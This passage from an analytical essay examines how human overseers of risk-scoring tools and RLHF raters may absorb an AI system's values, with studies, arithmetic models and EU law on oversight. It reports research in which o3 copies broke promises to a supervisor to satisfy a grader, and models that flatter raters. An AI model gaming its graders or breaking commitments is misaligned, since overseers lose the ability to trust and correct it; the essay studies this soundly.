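People's choices under moderate bias were not significantly different from the tool's. In the severe rows, their choices were slightly less biased than the tool's, but this need not mean they resisted it, because when the tool favours one group every time, people can depart from it in only one direction. If the tool always favoured white candidates, four in five participants used its advice to settle their choice, and the rest chose as they would have without it, participants would choose white candidates about 90 percent of the time.

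Participants here followed the advice much more closely than those in the European experiment, partly because of the study's design. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could use the advice as a tie-breaker without passing over anyone better. An employer with a strong favourite would probably not give that candidate up so easily.

Each participant also saw severely biased advice only once, which gave even an alert person no strong grounds for suspicion. A tool that chose two of the four good candidates at random would choose two from the same racial group a third of the time. The result is good evidence that people with no overall racial preference can pass on a tool's preference without intending to, but weak evidence that they would accept the bias if they saw it.

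Noticing bias does seem to matter. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people received biased advice while judging German and Turkish candidates. Those who noticed the bias relied on the advice less. The European professionals knew about the bias and followed the tool no less, but being told in advance that a tool uses gender may affect people less than noticing the bias themselves, and the professionals also had money at stake.

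Among participants who told Wilson and colleagues afterwards that the advice was unimportant, choices had shifted by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs. The shift was 49.3 points when the bias went against those stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people are better at spotting a bias they have heard of. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but if the finding holds, overseers could struggle to notice faulty values in an AI system. Its priorities could match no familiar human prejudice, so people would have had no practice in recognising them.

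Neither hiring experience nor stated beliefs about race made a detectable difference. Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with status. Half took it before seeing the résumés and half took it after. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotypes up to 13 points more often, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices. Perhaps the test only reminded them of stereotypes, and so prompted them to look for a fault without changing their values.

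None of this shows whether participants absorbed the bias. The task without advice always came first, so nobody chose alone after seeing a biased tool. Some people saw the balanced advice after the biased advice, but the published averages combine people who had seen opposite biases, so any lasting effects would tend to cancel out.

### Objecting only to unwelcome advice

Some overseers do object to a tool's priorities, but only when those priorities conflict with their own. Judge Garcia, for example, dismissed low scores for people with extended magazines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this selective adherence in experiments about evaluating teachers. Either an algorithm or a human expert gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence.

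Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to a person. In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction, algorithm or person, made no significant difference. Dutch civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped select families for childcare benefit investigations, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

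Dutch police officers behaved similarly when Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave them a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. The researchers argue that officers who trust their own judgement may correct a faulty tool but will also resist a fair tool that could have corrected them.

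In all of these cases, people objected more the further the tool's output was from what they already thought. This can work well as a check on facts if the overseer knows the case. As a check on values, it misses any fault the overseer shares, and it can also lead the overseer to reject a fair tool's output. Gaudeul and colleagues found some evidence of this when participants overrode the fair tool partly in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred.

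Selective adherence also makes it hard for overseers to notice when they have partly absorbed a tool's values. An overseer whose values have moved halfway towards the tool's will still object to its more extreme recommendations, and will feel as independent as before.

### Advisers with congenial reasons

A tool that explains its recommendations gives overseers another sign of its values, because the same recommendation can rest on different priorities. A program might advise a parent to turn down a promotion because children need their parents at home, or because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. A parent who sees only the advice can't tell which priority led to it.

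In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied which of these things people want an AI adviser to share with them. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a standard 21-item questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

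Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option favoured by the participant's measured values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a parent who put family first to take a promotion because the extra money would help them care for their children.

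When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask for advice, they most often chose the one that gave their reasons but reached the opposite verdict. It got 40 percent of the choices, 8.3 percentage points more than the chatbot that matched both their reasons and their verdict, and 10.1 points more than the one that matched only their verdict. People therefore seem to judge an adviser partly by the values it appeals to, and to tolerate a verdict that those values do not obviously support.

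The preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked participants to imagine using the chatbots for new tasks. The fully matching chatbot gained 12.9 points compared with the one that shared only participants' reasons. The share of participants who wanted no chatbot at all rose from 12 percent for a consultation to 38 percent if the chatbot would act on their behalf.

There are innocent explanations for the original preference. People may ask for advice because they want to hear the other side, and an opponent who shares their values is the most useful one to hear. "Opposite" also means opposite to the option that best matched participants' questionnaire scores, which some of them may not have preferred, since one value can support either option, as the promotion example shows. And 40 percent is not far above the third that each of the three chatbots would get by chance.

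Still, the result suggests how faulty priorities could get past a conscientious overseer. If a detention tool explains every recommendation in terms of protecting families, an overseer who cares about families may take the shared language as a sign of shared values, and become less ready to object to detaining someone whose family depends on him. Park and colleagues also cite research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. An overseer could therefore miss a fault because the AI's reasons appeal to them or because they agree with its conclusion. The participants in this experiment were choosing advisers for themselves and had no duty to check anything, so how far this applies to professional reviewers is a guess.

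### How disagreement can fall while the tool stays the same

Agencies often have no measure of a tool's values except how often their overseers disagree with it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this measure can mislead.

Suppose an overseer's decision threshold is 0.40 and the tool's is 0.20. Both assign the same risk to every case, and cases are spread evenly over risks from 0 to 1. They disagree when the risk is between 0.20 and 0.40, which is 20 percent of cases. If the overseer's threshold moves halfway to the tool's, to 0.30, they disagree in only 10 percent of cases, even though the tool hasn't changed.

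The same fall could have other causes. The table gives results for 1,000 cases. Its last column counts the people treated cautiously even though their risk is below 0.40, the overseer's original standard.

| What happened | Tool's threshold | Threshold the overseer acts on | Overrides | Cautious decisions below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.40 | 200 | 0 |
| Designers correct half of the gap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 100 | 0 |
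| Overseer absorbs half of the gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Overseer still believes in 0.40 but fears blame | 0.20 | 0.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Overseer absorbs the whole gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 200 |

An agency that tracked only overrides would see the same improvement in the three middle rows and would rate the last row best, even though the safeguard has failed completely there. Rising agreement alone therefore does not show that a tool is aligned with the values it is meant to serve.

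Signal detection doesn't solve this unless someone outside the arrangement sets the standard. The overseer who has absorbed half of the gap objects to all 100 recommendations that are faulty by the new standard of 0.30, with no false alarms. By the old standard of 0.40, 200 recommendations are faulty and the overseer misses half of them. The same decisions therefore give a hit rate of 100 percent by the new standard and 50 percent by the old one.

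Looking at which cases the overseer lets through would help a little. If the designers have changed the tool, its recommendations for people with risks between 0.20 and 0.30 will be different. But an overseer who has absorbed the tool's values and one who fears blame would both stop objecting above 0.30 and go on objecting below it. To tell them apart, the agency would have to see what they decide without the tool.

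The rate of disagreement also depends on how cases are spread across risk levels, and real cases are not spread evenly. Suppose police begin arresting more people for very minor offences and more for very serious ones, so that only a tenth of defendants have risks between 0.20 and 0.40. Disagreement again falls from 20 to 10 percent, although neither the tool nor the overseer has changed.

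## What the evidence implies for people who rate and review AI systems

A bail judge who comes to share a risk tool's priorities doesn't change the tool's formula. But companies train language models partly on people's judgements of earlier models' answers. If those people have moved towards a model's priorities, the next model may learn those priorities from their judgements.

During training, paid raters compare a model's answers and say which is better. Reviewers then look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour and advise on whether to release the model. Once it is in use, supervisors approve or stop its actions, for example when it proposes to delete a customer's files. Of the three groups, supervisors are most like a judge who is given a risk score, but raters have the most direct influence on later models.

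### How a rater's choice reaches the next model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a "reward model" to predict such choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the assumption behind the standard reward model, which amounts to this:

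chance of preferring the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − v))

Here u and v are the scores of the first and second answers. If the scores are equal, the chance that the rater prefers the first answer is 50 percent, and if the first score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73 percent. The formula does not account for changes in a rater's standards over time.

Developers often repeat the process with fresh answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used ratings gathered throughout training on the current model's answers, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) develops a similar approach. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with answers from successively better versions. As the weeks passed, raters more often found the two answers about equally good. Meta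 attributes this to better models producing answers that differ less in quality. That is probably right, but the same trend could appear if raters had grown used to the model's style.

Suppose a model rarely questions users' risky plans, and a new rater finds this careless. After reading several thousand answers, the rater comes to see going along with the user as normal and objecting as preachy, and starts choosing answers that go along. The reward model learns to score those answers highly. The developer trains the next model on those scores, so it questions risky plans no more often than the old one did, and its answers become the starting point for raters hired next month.

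How much damage this does depends on which side moves faster. Say the raters think answers should question 40 percent of risky plans, and the model questions 20 percent. In each round, the raters' standard, s, drifts a fraction d of the way towards the model's behaviour, m, while training moves the model a fraction t of the way towards the raters:

new s = s + d × (m − s)

new m = m + t × (s − m)

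The sum t × s + d × m stays the same from round to round, so s and m meet at (t × 40 + d × 20) / (t + d) percent.

| Raters' drift per round (d) | Correction by training per round (t) | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 36.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 23.3% |

Slight drift in the raters' values hardly matters when training corrects the model quickly. When training is slow, the raters' values move toward the model's more than the model's move toward theirs, and the raters end up just as satisfied as in the first row.

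Training will be slowest to correct faults that all of a model's answers share. If two answers from the same model both fail to question a user's plan, a rater comparing them can't reward questioning it. Raters also see these shared faults most consistently, so they have the most opportunity to get used to them.

### A model that learns to please a fixed grader

A model can also exploit graders whose standards stay the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred answers that agreed with them and judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A model that becomes more flattering under such raters is responding to a preference they already had.

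Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a general form of this problem. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences.

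Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. With a late version of o3, the copy that had learned the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the other copy 9 percent. With an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on, which is good evidence that this run made the model more responsive to its grader. The experiment could not test whether graders change, because the documents fixed the grader's preferences.

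Asking raters to mark old answers again can help distinguish a model that has learned to please them from a drift in their own standards. If their standards have drifted, they will mark last year's answers differently than they did last year, but otherwise the marks will stay the same, however well the new model pleases them. A developer who suspects a fault can ask raters what they would have wanted had they known everything the model did. This question is still useful if the model has only learned to please them, but raters whose standards have drifted may repeat the model's own priorities.

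### What studies of raters have found

Since the early days of RLHF, researchers have worried that raters' criteria might shift gradually as they do more of the work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) checked for this by including, in most batches, comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and a set of reference summaries, and tracking how often raters preferred each. The rates stayed roughly constant.

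This is the main evidence against drift, but it is limited. Raters can keep the same overall preference between two sources while changing their minds about a quality that both have or both lack. Short summaries also leave less room to express values than, say, advice about a divorce. Still, the check found no large change in raters' general standards, though it could have detected one.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among common sources of error in preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally, and that this preference grows with exposure to distressing content. Such drift would come from strain rather than from raters absorbing the model's values. The middle step of the loop is a conjecture because no known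 study has followed raters through months of reading one model's answers, or AI-written critiques of them, and then tested their standards without the AI.

There is better evidence for the next step, in which an AI's suggestions change the labels people choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations. In the main task, five people judged each of 200 excerpts from New York discussions about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority applied 40 percent of the labels it would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, a majority applied 81 to 87 percent of them, depending on how they were displayed.

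Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the people's labels, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them, enough to change an analyst's view of why people got vaccinated.

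Some of the extra agreement may have been an improvement, since people working through 20 labels alone probably overlook a few that fit. But GPT-4 and Llama, another language model, agreed with each other more than either did with unaided people, so they may share an idea of what the labels mean that differs from most people's. The experiment shows that people's labels can make a model look better without any change in the model. It doesn't show drift, because the suggestions were on the screen and nobody went back to working alone, so deference alone could explain the result.

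Similar problems appear when people check AI for safety. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent. But accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the others. The pattern was the same when Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

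The raters had therefore become worse at the part of the job where an independent check is most useful. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't confirm that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their raters could also see the help while rating, so deference is again a possible explanation.

Other work suggests that raters' preferences may be easy to change. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One person chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that removing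 the least consistent raters from two collections of ratings reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

People with weakly held preferences might drift easily, but they might also answer at random, which would give a model no consistent pattern to learn. Random error can be detected in principle, but Wu found it hard to spot in practice. Reversing a tenth of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shared drift could be even harder to detect, because a reward model can still predict raters well after their preferences have all shifted in the same direction.

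### Models of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people and an AI learn from each other while estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person makes private measurements, tells the AI what they believe and hears back a combination of everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on.

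If there are N participants including the AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2, a weight of 1 meaning as much trust as in one's own. Confidence that leaves the AI reaches N − 1 people, shrinks by a factor of λ2 on the way out and by λ1 on the way back. A round trip multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If the value is 1 or less, private measurements eventually outweigh the echo and everyone finds the truth. Above 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence and the group settles on a false belief. With 100 people and one AI, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cause this. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger crowd, so the value doesn't automatically exceed 1 for a chatbot with millions of users.

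Unlike the raters in the earlier arithmetic, these people can become sure of something that neither they nor the AI initially believed. The result depends on nobody correcting for the echo, and Qiu and colleagues say that current training methods do treat human feedback as something an AI can't influence. But in their model, people are estimating a fact, and new measurements keep moving their estimates towards it. There are no such measurements for a question like how often an assistant should challenge its user, so raters whose views drift have less to correct them, and it is less clear what would count as being wrong.

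The researchers looked for signs of the loop in records from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops happened. The findings concern what users write about, so they are only indirect evidence of how raters judge.

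### Oversight in case a model's values are flawed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants Claude to avoid undermining human oversight and, for now, to give this priority over its other ethical principles (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Its reason is that training is imperfect, so models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves".

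The argument for having AI models accept human correction rests on four cases. A model with good values that accepts correction loses a little when people wrongly overrule it. If its values are bad but it accepts correction, people can avert the harm. A model that resists correction is safe only by luck if its values are good, and could be catastrophic if they are bad. Accepting correction therefore sacrifices little if a model's values are good and may prevent great harm if they are bad.

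The argument holds for the model's conduct, but the benefit in the second case depends on people noticing the bad values. If the reviewers have absorbed those values, they won't think to correct the model, even if it would obey every correction.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to use only legitimate means to change its overseers' minds, and they treat influence that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. They also accept that people can reasonably depend on an AI they can't check, as they do on a good doctor, provided their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. These standards suit deliberate persuasion better than gradual, unintended changes in raters' judgment. If a model always answers in the same slightly careless way, its raters may get used to it even though the model has nothing to disclose.

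A written standard should help, because a document doesn't shift with daily exposure as a rater might. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, including to rank responses. But the constitution isn't wholly independent of the models. According to its acknowledgements, several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. The human authors chose what to keep, and nothing suggests that the models' contributions distorted it, but reviewers who want a standard written without Claude's input would need a different one.

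### How far the evidence from risk scores carries over

The findings about incentives probably carry over best. Reviewers who work for an AI company resemble immigration officers more than judges, since their employer owns the model, sets the standard and wants to release a product. Raters face a different pressure, because researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good work, and a rater who disagrees may look unreliable. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing all raters the same AI suggestions automatically raises agreement.

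Judges' indifference to risk scores is a poor guide to how raters will respond to AI systems. Virginia's judges seem to have lost interest in their risk score, and Pennsylvania's were barely aware of theirs, but raters have to read a model's answers to do their job. They may also rate the same model thousands of times, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's own first answers moved steadily towards the AI's over only 300 trials.

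Language models also produce reasons, unlike systems that output only a score, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes them more influential. Reasons seemed to matter in Venerina and colleagues' experiment but made no detectable difference in Krügel and colleagues'. The length of an answer may matter more than its arguments, since a page of advice contains many small choices about what to mention and what to treat as normal.

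Raters also often have less to check against. Allegheny County's child welfare workers caught wrong scores partly because they could open the family's records, but a rater often has only the question and the answers. Judges have decades of opinions about crime, while few people have a settled view on how an AI should respond to a user who wants to quit a job in anger. Ikeda's participants were easier to influence on the dilemma that divided people evenly, which is a reason to expect raters' views to shift more than judges' views.

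Reviewers who are looking for faults may better resist an AI's influence. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative attitudes to AI corrected its labels more often and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were right. However, the task had objective answers, and over half the participants never took the attitude survey. Vicente and Matute's warning about AI errors also reduced the mistakes people kept making after they no longer had the AI's help.

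But looking for faults does not guarantee good judgment. Shi and colleagues' study included detailed plans that were in fact unsafe, and raters judged 89.7 percent of these correctly without help but only 81.2 percent with Sonnet's. Raters also need an idea of what counts as a fault, and drift would change that idea. Someone hired to find dangerous chemistry in a model's answers will probably still recognise it after a year, but may be less consistent in judging whether an answer is too deferential.

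### When moving towards a model is learning

The standards raters start with deserve no special protection, because people who favour assertive or flattering answers could become better raters by reading better answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness that drew on laws and medical sources. A rater who learned from such answers and marked differently afterwards would be doing the job better. Developers also change raters' criteria on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which training people, or rewording the question, made their choices fit a chosen preference model more closely.

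Some changes in ratings involve no change in values. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who doubts the car's driving should prefer the long road. If the rater then learns that the car drives superbly, the short road becomes the better choice, even though the rater cares about time and safety as much as before. In their human study, priming people about what an AI agent could do changed which behaviour they preferred. They argue that accurate beliefs about an agent's abilities lead to better training, so this kind of update is welcome if the new belief is accurate.

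Someone who learns from a model should agree with it more often where it is right, but not where it is wrong. Shi and colleagues' raters agreed with it more often in both cases, which looks more like general reliance than learning. This comparison can't be made on questions of value, because they have no answer key.

An experiment could avoid this problem by using two models with opposite leanings, such as one that tends to protect users from risk and one that tends to respect their choices. Researchers would randomly assign raters to spend several months with one of the models, then have all of them judge the same new answers without any AI and estimate how likely each answer was to lead to harm. If both groups had learned something true about what good advice looks like, their standards should have moved closer together. If each group's standards had moved towards those of its own model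 while the groups agreed about the likely harms, the raters' values would have depended on which model they were assigned.

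## Ways to keep an overseer's judgement independent

Most rules on human oversight try to stop people from relying too much on a tool, which helps against deference. But an overseer who has absorbed the tool's priorities may not be relying on it at all, since they would now make the same decision without it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces,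 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the details were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

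Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a mismatch because the duty to make overseers aware of the bias falls on the company that builds the system, while the bias arises in the workplace that uses it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since often nobody knows what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The duty does not cover absorption, because a reviewer who has come to share a tool's threshold could be fully aware of automation bias and correctly report that they were not over-relying on the tool.

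Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

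In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a human make the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores.

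So the legal test depends on how much influence the score has, which researchers also try to measure. But a loan officer who had come to share SCHUFA's idea of a bad risk might turn down the same applicants without drawing on the score.

The European Commission has proposed to stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among member states seemed to drop this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions.

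### Green's objection to oversight rules

Other governments have similar rules. An article published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, cites a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. It also cites a Washington State facial recognition law that requires a reviewer with authority to change the decision.

Green (2021), who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argues that they do harm. He thinks people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. ICE, for example, defended its detention tool by saying that officers always made the final decision.

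Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

The main reply is that oversight can work if institutions design it properly and test it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They write that effective overseers need access to the relevant facts about the system and the case, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. An institution can check whether its overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and compare how well they do so with different screens or procedures.

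Real arrangements often fail the second condition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives a British example in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

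AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Users who lack the information or authority to prevent a failure may still be blamed for it.

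Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, since he would accept oversight that evidence supports and the seminar's participants want to collect that evidence. His pessimism about human oversight is too sweeping when it comes to factual errors, because Allegheny County's child welfare workers caught some wrong scores. It is more convincing about faulty values, which the European recruiters and bankers let through even when they knew about them.

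The seminar's four conditions also don't rule out absorption. An overseer could have all the facts, full authority, good self-control and a sincere wish to protect people, and still apply a threshold they picked up from the tool.

### Warnings and explanations

The easiest remedy is to make overseers aware that they may trust an AI too much, and Article 14 relies heavily on this. In the experiments described earlier, a warning reduced mistakes about tissue samples but did not stop a slanted writing assistant from changing people's opinions. Warnings therefore seem to help most when people have something to check, which they often lack when the fault is in a tool's values.

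Professional experience does not reliably protect people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS recommends showing operators how confident the system is and explaining its output clearly, so that they can judge whether its logic is sound.

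However, explanations could make overseers less independent. Giving reasons seemed to make the supposed AI more influential in Venerina and colleagues' experiment, though it made no detectable difference to Dutch police officers or to people who read ChatGPT's advice. An explanation is more useful if it gives the overseer something to dispute. An officer can see the value judgement in "We recommend detention above a 25 percent risk", whereas "this person poses a serious danger" hides it.

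### Judging the case before seeing the tool

Some oversight schemes ask people to record their own decision before they see the tool's output. The idea is to prevent anchoring and to give people a position of their own to defend.

In the experiments with risk scores and tissue samples, neither committing to an answer first nor practising alone made people less open to the tool's influence.

Recording first answers can reveal absorption but can't prevent it, since an overseer whose values have shifted will apply the new ones to the next case. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, even people's first answers drifted towards the AI's, which the researchers noticed only because they had those answers. An agency that kept first answers could likewise check whether officers' first decisions on similar cases grew closer to the tool's over the years.

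For this to work, the agency would need an estimate of risk with each first answer, so it could tell whether an overseer who later changed their answer had changed their view of the risk or of how much risk is acceptable. It should also keep the first answers from supervisors, because overseers may write them to please a manager who will read them.

The price is time. In a five-minute bail hearing, a judge who has not finished reading the file has no considered judgement to record.

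### Showing less advice

Giving overseers a prediction without a recommendation is meant to reduce deference. If the system doesn't recommend detention, a judge who releases someone isn't going against advice. The best evidence of how much this might achieve comes from Kentucky, where Albright estimated that, for borderline defendants, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by about 5 or 6 percentage points beyond any effect of the risk label. Dropping such a recommendation might remove an effect of roughly that size, though part of it may have come from the law behind the advice.

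But a number can act as advice too. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to run a test. Colours and words such as "high" make this more likely. A plain frequency, such as "about 12 in 100 people like this missed a court date", leaves more of the decision to the judge, who can compare the figure with a threshold. It would not, however, remove the extra caution that a bare score seemed to cause in Green and Chen's loan task.

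Removing recommendations also makes decisions worse when the recommendations are better than the overseer's own judgement. Without them, judges may treat similar defendants very differently, and Kentucky's legislature introduced its recommendation because it thought judges were too strict.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest a compromise in which the tool gives advice only when it has strong evidence. The penalty for mistakes made against advice then applies only where the advice is usually right. Their simplest example can show how much this might help. The judge has one clue about a defendant and the tool has another. Each clue is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant will do harm if the two add up to 1 or more.

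Suppose the tool recommends jail whenever its clue is above 0.5, and release otherwise. It recommends jail for a defendant, but the judge's own clue about him is 0.2. He will do harm only if the tool's clue is at least 0.8. The judge knows only that the tool's clue is between 0.5 and 1, so the chance of harm is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent. If the judge thinks both mistakes are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, he should jail the defendant only if the chance of harm is above 50 percent, so he should release him. An added loss of 2 for mistakes made against advice lowers that threshold to 25 percent, so the judge jails him.

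Now suppose that the tool gives advice only when its clue is in the top or bottom third of the range. Working out the average over all defendants gives these results:

| What the tool does | Mistakes per 100 cases, no penalty | Mistakes per 100 cases, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 25 | 25 |
| Gives advice in every case | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Gives advice in two thirds of cases | 8.3 | 9.7 |

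Giving no recommendation in the middle third helps even without a penalty, because "jail" then means that the tool's evidence is strong. It helps more with the penalty, because the judge is free to use their own clue in those cases. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that if overriding one recommendation carries an especially heavy penalty, the tool should give that recommendation less often. Because judges are blamed mostly for lenient mistakes, the tool would usually have to recommend detention in fewer cases than its designers would otherwise choose.

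The example is only arithmetic, and it makes silence look better than it should in one respect. A tool that always stays silent in the middle third withholds useful information. If it showed the judge its clue, the judge could add it to their own and never make a mistake. Real evidence never settles a case so neatly, and real judges may feel pressure from the number, so withholding it could still be worthwhile, but that needs to be tested in an experiment with people.

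Withholding advice is also a weaker protection against faulty values than against faulty forecasts. A tool that recommends detention above a risk of 0.25 might withhold advice for risks between 0.20 and 0.30. It would still advise a judge whose own threshold is 0.5 to detain everyone between 0.30 and 0.50, whom the judge's values favour releasing. To protect that judge's independence, the tool would have to withhold advice across the whole range of risks over which reasonable people disagree, even if its forecasts were precise.

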